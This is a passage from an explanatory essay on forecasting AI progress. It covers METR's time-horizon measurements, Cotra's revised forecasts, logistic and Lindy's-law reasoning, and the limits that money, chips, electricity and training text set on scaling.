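But a month-long project is also easier to divide among several people than an hour-long task, as Cotra discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Nobody can usefully divide the job of fixing one bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A project that takes years always needs dividing. Cotra compares these longer projects to a school test with a hundred sums, which is a hundred separate thirty-second tasks.

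If large projects are mostly collections of smaller ones, AI systems that can do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed to understand the whole might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. The target could therefore be closer than the project's length suggests, and the ability to do tasks a quarter of that length might already be enough for some purposes.

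### Work that needs judgment

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks the result, and they don't require dealing with other people. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code would often be faster. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and its researchers expect horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The measure doesn't work in some fields. When METR tried it on understanding videos, the time a person needed was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed.

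The November update included tasks that no program can score. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. In another, AI systems rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check each answer. Other work lags behind because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

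Judgment has improved, however. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Two verbal grades can't show whether the improvement is exponential. There are also few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger criticism, based on figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Faisal reports that Naam puts the horizon on real work, for an 80% chance of success, at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. METR-style estimates for the same models are 41 and 33 times as long, roughly six and nine hours. Naam also finds that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied,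 and that the gap about tripled.

The gap is probably real, since METR reports worse results on messier tasks, but its size is open to doubt. The longer horizons in Naam's comparison are converted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, one of the objections Naam answers in an addendum. Suppose that 15% of the tasks staff hand over are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. An AI must then succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon of the imaginary AI from earlier would fall from 12 minutes to about two and a half, while its 50% horizon would fall only from one hour to 40 minutes.

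A constant share of impossible tasks would not make the gap grow, though. The gap may be growing because staff have started giving better models messier work, or because models really are improving faster at neat, checkable problems than at doing a job. In the second case, METR's chart would be right about the tasks it covers but a poor forecast of employment, which was Drum's subject.

### Were informed people still surprised?

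In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published the essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared public discussion of AI to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when commentators treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility although the growth in cases already made it likely. Similarly, he wrote, people notice that AI still makes mistakes in programming and conclude that it will never program as well as a person. He extended METR's trend and predicted that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by the middle of 2026. By METR's central estimate, Opus 4.6 did so in February 2026.

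Schrittwieser's diagnosis fits someone who judges the lake by its present level, but it doesn't explain the mistake Cotra made four months later. Few people had thought harder about exponential growth in AI than Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40.

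Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative", since AI was unlikely to still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at the recent pace. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours.

A linear forecast made in January would have been about half of Cotra's. The horizon had grown from one hour to 5.3 hours in the nine months before Opus 4.5, or by about half an hour a month. At that rate, it would reach between 11 and 12 hours by the end of 2026.

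Cotra compounded correctly but used too long a doubling time. The trend since 2019, in which the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. Going from 5 hours to 24 in a year takes a doubling time of a little over five months. METR's estimate later that January was just over four months for models since 2023, and in November it was 3.6 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring the horizon to 50 hours, about twice Cotra's median. The students who misjudged epidemics in laboratory experiments mostly made a different mistake, underestimating the effect of a growth rate they knew.

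The new guess of 100 hours may have been too high. It required a doubling time of about 3.3 months from February onwards. By late November, METR estimated that the best models it had tested had a time horizon of about a working week, close to the 40 hours that Cotra had originally thought had a one-in-five chance of being exceeded. At the latest rate, reaching 100 hours would take another five months. The comparison is rough, since the November figure comes from different tasks and the strongest models of that month may have done better. February's estimate for Opus 4.6 was also a weak basis for a large correction, because its error range easily included the roughly 8.6 hours expected at 3.6 months per doubling.

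Informed people have also expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the LessWrong writer ryan_greenblatt recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments that AI would improve very fast in 2025. On that view, much larger-scale reinforcement learning might have led to an eight-hour horizon by August. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and models reached eight hours about half a year later. Growth in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no large jumps, and ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than usual.

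People who understand doubling can still overestimate or underestimate AI ability by a factor of two within a year, because they have to estimate the doubling time from a few noisy data points. In January 2026 the data supported a doubling time of anywhere from three to seven months. Choosing the long-run average was defensible, but the resulting forecast would have been wrong by a factor of three by the following November.

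### A lead that disappeared in about a year

In forecasting contests, AI clearly trailed people but then caught up quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. Ben Wilson, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. Their lead was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year before that.

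As in the Lake Michigan analogy, the size of the gap between AI and the professionals in the spring of 2025 did not show how fast it was closing. Someone who saw the results then could reasonably have thought the professionals were safe for years.

The contest doesn't show that anything doubled. It measured the difference between two teams, and bots that improved by a steady 20 points a year would also have erased a 20-point lead in a year. Three measurements are too few to distinguish steady improvement from accelerating improvement. The later results look less like Drum's lake, because the two teams stayed roughly level, whereas bots whose performance kept doubling should have pulled well ahead by the summer. There may be limited room to outperform the professionals at forecasting, since some events are nearly unpredictable for anyone.

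## Does a slow start mean the end is near, or can the growth stop first?

In 2013 Drum had no chart of doubling time horizons, only a quiz-show program and some experimental cars. He based an argument on how unimpressive they were, writing in his Mother Jones blog post that such examples were what one should expect as "mileposts along the road to AI", and that they demonstrated "how close we are". The lake story shows that a process can look hopeless fifteen years before it finishes, but Drum went further and treated looking hopeless as a sign that it was about to finish.

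### Testing the milepost argument

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the effect of new evidence on the probability of a hypothesis. Let *F* be the hypothesis that the lake will fill by 2025, *S* the alternative that the growth will stall first, and *E* the evidence, a few inches of water in 2010. Then

P(*F* | *E*) = P(*E* | *F*) × P(*F*) / [P(*E* | *F*) × P(*F*) + P(*E* | *S*) × P(*S*)]

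P(*F*) is the probability that the lake is going to fill, judged before anyone looks at it, and P(*F* | *E*) is the probability after someone sees a few inches of water in 2010. P(*E* | *F*) is the chance of seeing those few inches in 2010 if the lake is going to fill.

Imagine 100 lakes that have all followed Drum's rule and are all a thousandth full in 2010. In 50 of them, the pouring will continue until they are full by 2025. In the other 50, the supply will run out before they are full. Someone on the shore sees a few inches of water in every case, so P(*E* | *F*) and P(*E* | *S*) are both 1. The formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, the same probability as before the observer looked. If only 10 of the 100 lakes were going to fill, the probability would be 10% both before and after looking.

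The same calculation refutes the sceptic Drum was arguing against, who says that so little water after seventy years proves the lake will never fill. That evidence fits both outcomes equally well. Drum's analogy is therefore a good reply to the claim that a slow start means the end is far away, but it does not support the claim that the end is near.

Real evidence is rarely so evenly balanced. Suppose someone in 2013 thought there was a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Suppose they also thought a program like Watson was 90% likely to exist by 2013 if AI was on course for that, and 80% likely if progress was going to stall at narrow tools. They should then have raised their estimate from 30% to about 33% because of Watson.

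A higher water level would be much better evidence that a lake will fill, because many of the failing lakes never reach it. The lake is about a tenth full in 2020. If 40 of the 50 failing lakes stop below that level, the other 10 reach it along with the 50 successful ones. An observer who sees a lake a tenth full should then put its chance of filling at 50 in 60, or 83%.

If the doubling continues, the first visible water helps to date the process. On Drum's schedule, about ten doublings are left at that point. But people disagreed about whether the doubling would continue, and people had been too confident about it before. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. He too could point to some early systems, including programs that proved theorems in logic and played draughts.

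Drum was right that far more capable machines would follow Watson, though they were not developed from it. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022, and the language models that surpassed Watson work on different principles.

### Stories about lakes that filled

The choice of stories makes the milepost argument seem stronger than it is. In each one, growth continues until the lily covers the pond, the bacteria fill the bottle or Lake Michigan is full. The stories leave out cases where growth stops early, such as a lily that stops spreading at 2% of the pond.

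Suppose that at each doubling a growing process has a 10% chance of stalling for good. Of all the processes that reach a thousandth of their target, 0.9^10, or 35%, will complete the remaining ten doublings. Someone who studies only these successes will see that each once stood at a thousandth of its target, but will miss the other 65%, which reached the same point and then stalled. Even a 5% chance of stalling at each doubling would stop 40% of the processes.

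Epidemics have had both outcomes. In 2003 the SARS virus spread to more than two dozen countries, and health authorities stopped it after about 8,000 recorded cases. In 2020 a related virus spread worldwide.

### The comparison with early COVID-19

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a Substack post, repeats a comparison it credits to Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement. When nearly all COVID-19 cases were still in Wuhan, many people in that movement predicted that the disease would spread worldwide and infect millions. News reports meanwhile advised against alarm because the virus had infected only about 300 people outside China. The forecasters did better because they looked at how fast the number of cases was growing instead of how large it was.

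They also knew a great deal about what they were extrapolating. Each infected person passed the virus to two or three others within about a week, through ordinary contact. Almost nobody was immune, so the virus had room to spread. Going from 300 cases to the world's population would take about 25 doublings, and the forecast of millions needed fewer than 15. If each case infects 2.5 others, the epidemic starts to shrink once 60% of people are immune, because then each case infects only one more (2.5 × 0.4 = 1). The theory of epidemics explained why cases doubled and set a limit on their growth, and the chart directly measured what people feared.

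Even so, the extrapolation worked only for a while. When growth in the United States slowed in April 2020, recorded cases were only 0.2% of the population. Infections outnumbered recorded cases, but the virus was still far from running out of people to infect. Growth slowed because people stayed at home, which nobody could have predicted from the early case counts.

AI forecasters have less information, because nobody knows what ceiling AI ability has, or has a theory of why scaling laws hold that would show where they stop. The post concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for COVID-19. The lake analogy supports the post's modest main conclusion, that nobody should be confident of a plateau merely because AI is not yet very advanced. The post's long-range arithmetic is less convincing. It points out that a quantity that doubles twice a year grows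 a millionfold in a decade. At that pace, if AI could do tasks that take one hour at the start of the decade, it could do tasks that take about 500 years of full-time work by the end, and it is hard to say what such a task would be.

### The logistic curve

The standard model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838 to describe populations. If *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the time when the quantity reaches half of *K*, its size at time *t* is

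*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

The growth rate at any moment, as a fraction of the current size, is

*r* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

so it falls in proportion to how much of the room is in use. At 1% of the ceiling the quantity still grows at 99% of its initial rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90%. At half the ceiling the growth rate has fallen by half. This is the turning point, also called the inflection point. Before it, each year adds more than the last, and after it, each year adds less.

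The next table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate.

| Initial doubling times elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4,503 | 891 |

After seven doubling times, the quantity with the lowest ceiling is only 11% below the one with no ceiling. Measurements of AI are not precise enough to reveal that gap. METR's time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and a logistic curve is not a factor of two below the matching exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. A change in the growth rate is no easier to detect. If the doubling time lengthened from 131 days to 146, as it would at a tenth of the ceiling, the new value would still be inside METR's original error range. METR gives a similar reason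 for not fitting a logistic curve to its data, which is that small differences in the measurements lead to wildly different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

The last part of the climb also takes much longer than exponential growth would suggest. An exponential goes from 1% to 99% of the ceiling in fewer than seven doubling times. A logistic curve takes about 13 of its initial doubling times, and needs about seven just to get halfway. If Lake Michigan filled along a logistic curve that leveled off at the brim, it would be 1% full in 2015, half full in 2025 and 99% full in about 2035.

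A ceiling well above the target hardly matters, however. Compared with pure exponential growth, a ceiling *K* delays the arrival at a target *N* by about

*T* × log2(1 / (1 − *N*/*K*))

where *T* is the initial doubling time. If the ceiling is ten times the target, the delay is 0.15 doublings, which is less than three months at Drum's pace. If the ceiling is twice the target, the delay is one doubling, or 18 months. If the ceiling is only 1% above the target, it is nearly seven doublings, or ten years, and if the ceiling is below the target the process never gets there. Knowing that growth must end some day therefore does not change a forecast much. The forecaster needs some reason to think that the ceiling is near the target or below it.

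### An S-curve through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI might already be close to a ceiling. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would not reach its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, until far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

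The two results differ largely because METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves. Both methods choose the curve with the smallest squared errors. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for every model. The error is 32 minutes for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes and 0.8 minutes for a model with a horizon of four minutes, so the squared errors are 1,024 and 0.64. The first model therefore counts 1,600 times as much as the second on the raw scale, whereas the two count the same on a logarithmic scale.

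A fit to raw times therefore depends mostly on the five models from 2025 and very little on those from the six years before. During 2025 the record horizon on METR's original tasks rose at a fairly steady pace, from about one hour to nearly three. That could be the middle of an S-curve or a short, slightly noisy stretch of an exponential.

By Ge and colleagues' measure, the S-curve was typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise errors in raw time and METR did not. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. A logarithmic scale suits these data better than raw time, because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon, so a fit to raw times gives the most weight to the least certain measurements. The logarithmic scale is imperfect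 too, because Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard for AI.

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting. They split a model's ability into a base, which comes mainly from pretraining, and reasoning, which developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Leaving out some constants, the model is

horizon = base × (1 + reasoning)

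where both parts follow S-curves. Their estimates put the turning point of the base in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. On this account, the first S-curve was flattening just as the second one began to climb, and the combination looked like a single exponential.

A product of S-curves can keep growing for a long time. If three technologies each double a system's ability every year early on, together they multiply it by eight each year. That factor falls to four when the first technology levels off and to two when the second does, and growth ends when the third levels off. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that AI needs new breakthroughs to keep growing exponentially. In the version they prove, percentage growth can only decline, which doesn't match the acceleration that METR has measured since 2023. Growth can accelerate in the model they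 fitted to the data, because that model adds a reasoning term to 1, and the term starts out small compared with 1.

They also tried the same model with two exponentials in place of the two S-curves. It was typically off by 54 minutes, compared with 14 for the S-curves. But two exponentials can reproduce METR's single one, which was off by only 18 minutes. Much of the gap must therefore come from fitting the curves to AI models' results on individual tasks, not from the shape of the curves.

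Later models went well above the projections. The first S-curve reaches half its ceiling in June 2025. On METR's original tasks, the best models just before and after that date, o3 and GPT-5, had horizons of about 1.5 and 2.3 hours, so the ceiling should be between 3 and 4.6 hours. In December, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR had published an estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Ge and colleagues' data stop at the model before it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same week as the paper, and its horizon was about 12 hours, though with a very wide error range. METR's newer tasks produce longer horizons for recent models, which could raise the implied ceiling to about 7 hours, still well below the estimate for Opus 4.6.

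The second model needs a separate test because it follows METR's old trend until early July 2026 and levels off only later. If the horizon doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's level, it would be just under six hours by that July. Opus 4.6 had a horizon about twice that long in February, and in November METR found horizons of about a working week. The November tasks were different, but under the model, reasoning could double only once more after June.

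Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and described a plateau as an alternative, but did not claim to have shown that AI was levelling off. They also made an exception for major breakthroughs. That exception makes their idea hard to refute, because anyone can attribute further growth to a new S-curve that has just begun. The idea still usefully describes how progress happens, but it can't be used to date the plateau unless someone can tell when the breakthroughs will stop.

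A test can also have its own ceiling. METR's January tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If METR had kept using only those tasks, its estimates might have bunched together near the top, and a logistic curve fitted to them would have levelled off at the test's limit. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues said that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

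### How long does an unexplained trend last?

Scott Alexander used the paper as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026. He agrees that no process can grow forever, but complains that people who say so tend to assume the growth will end at the moment they are looking at it.

Two of his other examples are official forecasts. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the United Nations kept predicting that they were about to level out, but they kept falling. The International Energy Agency predicted in each annual outlook that the amount of new solar capacity added per year would stop growing, but it kept growing. The forecasters were right that these trends would end, and South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, but they had been predicting an imminent end for years.

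His air speed example, by contrast, shows that growth can stop. The record rose as engines changed from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Each type improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set the present record of about 3,500 kilometres per hour in 1976. Progress stopped there because no government or company wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for it. A forecast that extended the trend from the first half of the twentieth century would have greatly overestimated speeds in the second half.

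Alexander chose his examples of failed forecasts because the trends in them continued, so they have the same weakness as Drum's stories. Someone could just as easily collect examples of trends that stopped early. Alexander's examples show that it is hard to predict when a trend will end, but not how often trends continue.

For that he turns to a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law, which says that a trend nobody understands will probably last about as long again as it already has. The argument assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment of its life. If it has lasted *t* years so far, the chance that it will last more than *s* years longer is

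*t* / (*t* + *s*)

To see why, let *u* be the fraction of the trend's life that has passed, so its whole life is *t*/*u* years. The trend has more than *s* years left if *t*/*u* is greater than *t* + *s*, which means that *u* is less than *t*/(*t* + *s*). At a random moment, *u* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the chance that the trend has more than *s* years left is *t*/(*t* + *s*).

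Alexander dates the era of scaling up AI models from 2019, seven years before he wrote. Under the rule, the chance that the trend lasts at least seven more years is 7/14, or 50%, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. These predictions are very vague, with a 90% range from about four more months to 133 more years. The median is seven more years, but the average is infinite because a few trends in the model last almost forever.

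The answer also depends on when the trend began. METR's faster doubling started in about 2023. If that is the relevant trend, it was three years old when Alexander wrote, and its chance of ending within two years was 40%. If the relevant trend is the growth of computing power since 1940, the chance was about 2%. The rule gives no way to choose between these descriptions, which both fit the same history.

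Most people hear about a trend when it is already spectacular, which makes it more likely to be in the later part of its life. This doesn't always hold, as the case of the solar forecasters shows, but it undermines the formula's assumption that people come across trends at random moments.

The rule fails for anything that wears out or uses up a limited supply. A 95-year-old woman, for example, will not live another 95 years. Exponential growth in AI uses up money, chips and electricity faster every year. If the cost of a training run kept rising 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach $6.4 trillion in 2032, about a fifth of the American economy. The trend in AI ability might last seven more years, but the growth in training spending that helps drive it almost certainly can't continue at that rate for that long.

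Alexander says the best method is to understand the process, and he offers Lindy's law only to people who treat AI as a black box. He reports that forecasters who have studied data centres in detail think AI can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. He argues that anyone who predicts that AI will never reach some alarming level must either present a model of its growth or explain why they reject Lindy's law. That is a fair demand, but it applies equally to anyone who predicts that AI will reach that level.

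### Money, chips, electricity and text

The limits on AI's inputs are easier to estimate than the limits on its ability. The table shows when four inputs would reach a rough limit if recent growth continued. Growth in each input must slow by its extrapolated date.

| Input | Recent level | Growth a year | Rough limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | 3.5-fold | 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion | 2030 |
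| Chips for the largest training run | 5 × 10^26 operations (2025) | 5-fold, against 2.5-fold for the stock of chips | a tenth of the world's AI chips for nine months | 2031 |
| Electricity for all AI chips | about 20 gigawatts (end of 2025) | 2-fold | all the electricity the world now generates | 2033 |
| Text for the largest training run | 36 trillion tokens (2025) | 2.2-fold | 300 trillion tokens of public text | late 2027 |

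Cotra used the same spending limit and $1 billion starting point in Bio Anchors. At the slower growth she expected, spending would have reached the limit in the early 2040s. Faster growth has brought forward both the forecast date for AI and, by more than ten years, the date when spending would reach the limit. Companies' total spending can't keep doubling for long either. In February 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres. That is about 2% of US GDP, and four more doublings would take it to a third. Investors will pay for the next doubling only if they expect AI to earn the money back, so this ceiling depends on how useful the models turn out to be.

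The supply of chips leaves somewhat more room for growth. At the end of 2025, the world's stock was equivalent to 20 million H100s. Running for nine months at 40% of its rated speed, that stock would perform about 1.9 × 10^29 operations, 380 times as many as it took to train Grok 4. But training runs are growing faster than the stock of chips, so the largest run's share of the stock doubles every year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the world's chips would need all of them for a single nine-month run in about five years. After that, its training runs could grow only as fast as its supply of chips.

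Twenty million H100s would draw 14 gigawatts at their rated power. Cooling and other equipment add to this, but newer chips do more work per watt, so 20 gigawatts is a reasonable guess for the total. The world's power stations generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average, so AI used less than 1% of their output. As in Bartlett's bottle, only seven or eight doublings would take it from there to 100%. Local shortages will come long before 2033, because a single data centre can need as much electricity as a city, and new power lines and power stations take years to build.

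Text could run out before the other inputs, but its limit is also the easiest to get around. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025. Under a common recipe, developers increase the text in proportion to the square root of the training compute, which means 2.2-fold a year at the current pace. The supply would then run out between mid-2026 and mid-2029. However, developers can train on the same text several times or have models write new material, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming needs little human text. Alexander notes that researchers keep finding ways past such "data walls", though nobody knows how long that will continue.

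Reaching one of these limits would slow AI down without stopping it. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would double every seven and a half months instead of every three. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

AI systems may be starting to make up for this by doing some of the research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. It found that abilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts recursive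 self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check the finding properly. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further acceleration. This is good evidence that AI research was not about to stall in the autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence about the following years, because a process at a tenth of its ceiling has lost only a tenth of its growth rate and would look much like one with no ceiling. Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a model needs, but human and AI researchers would still have to wait for new power stations.
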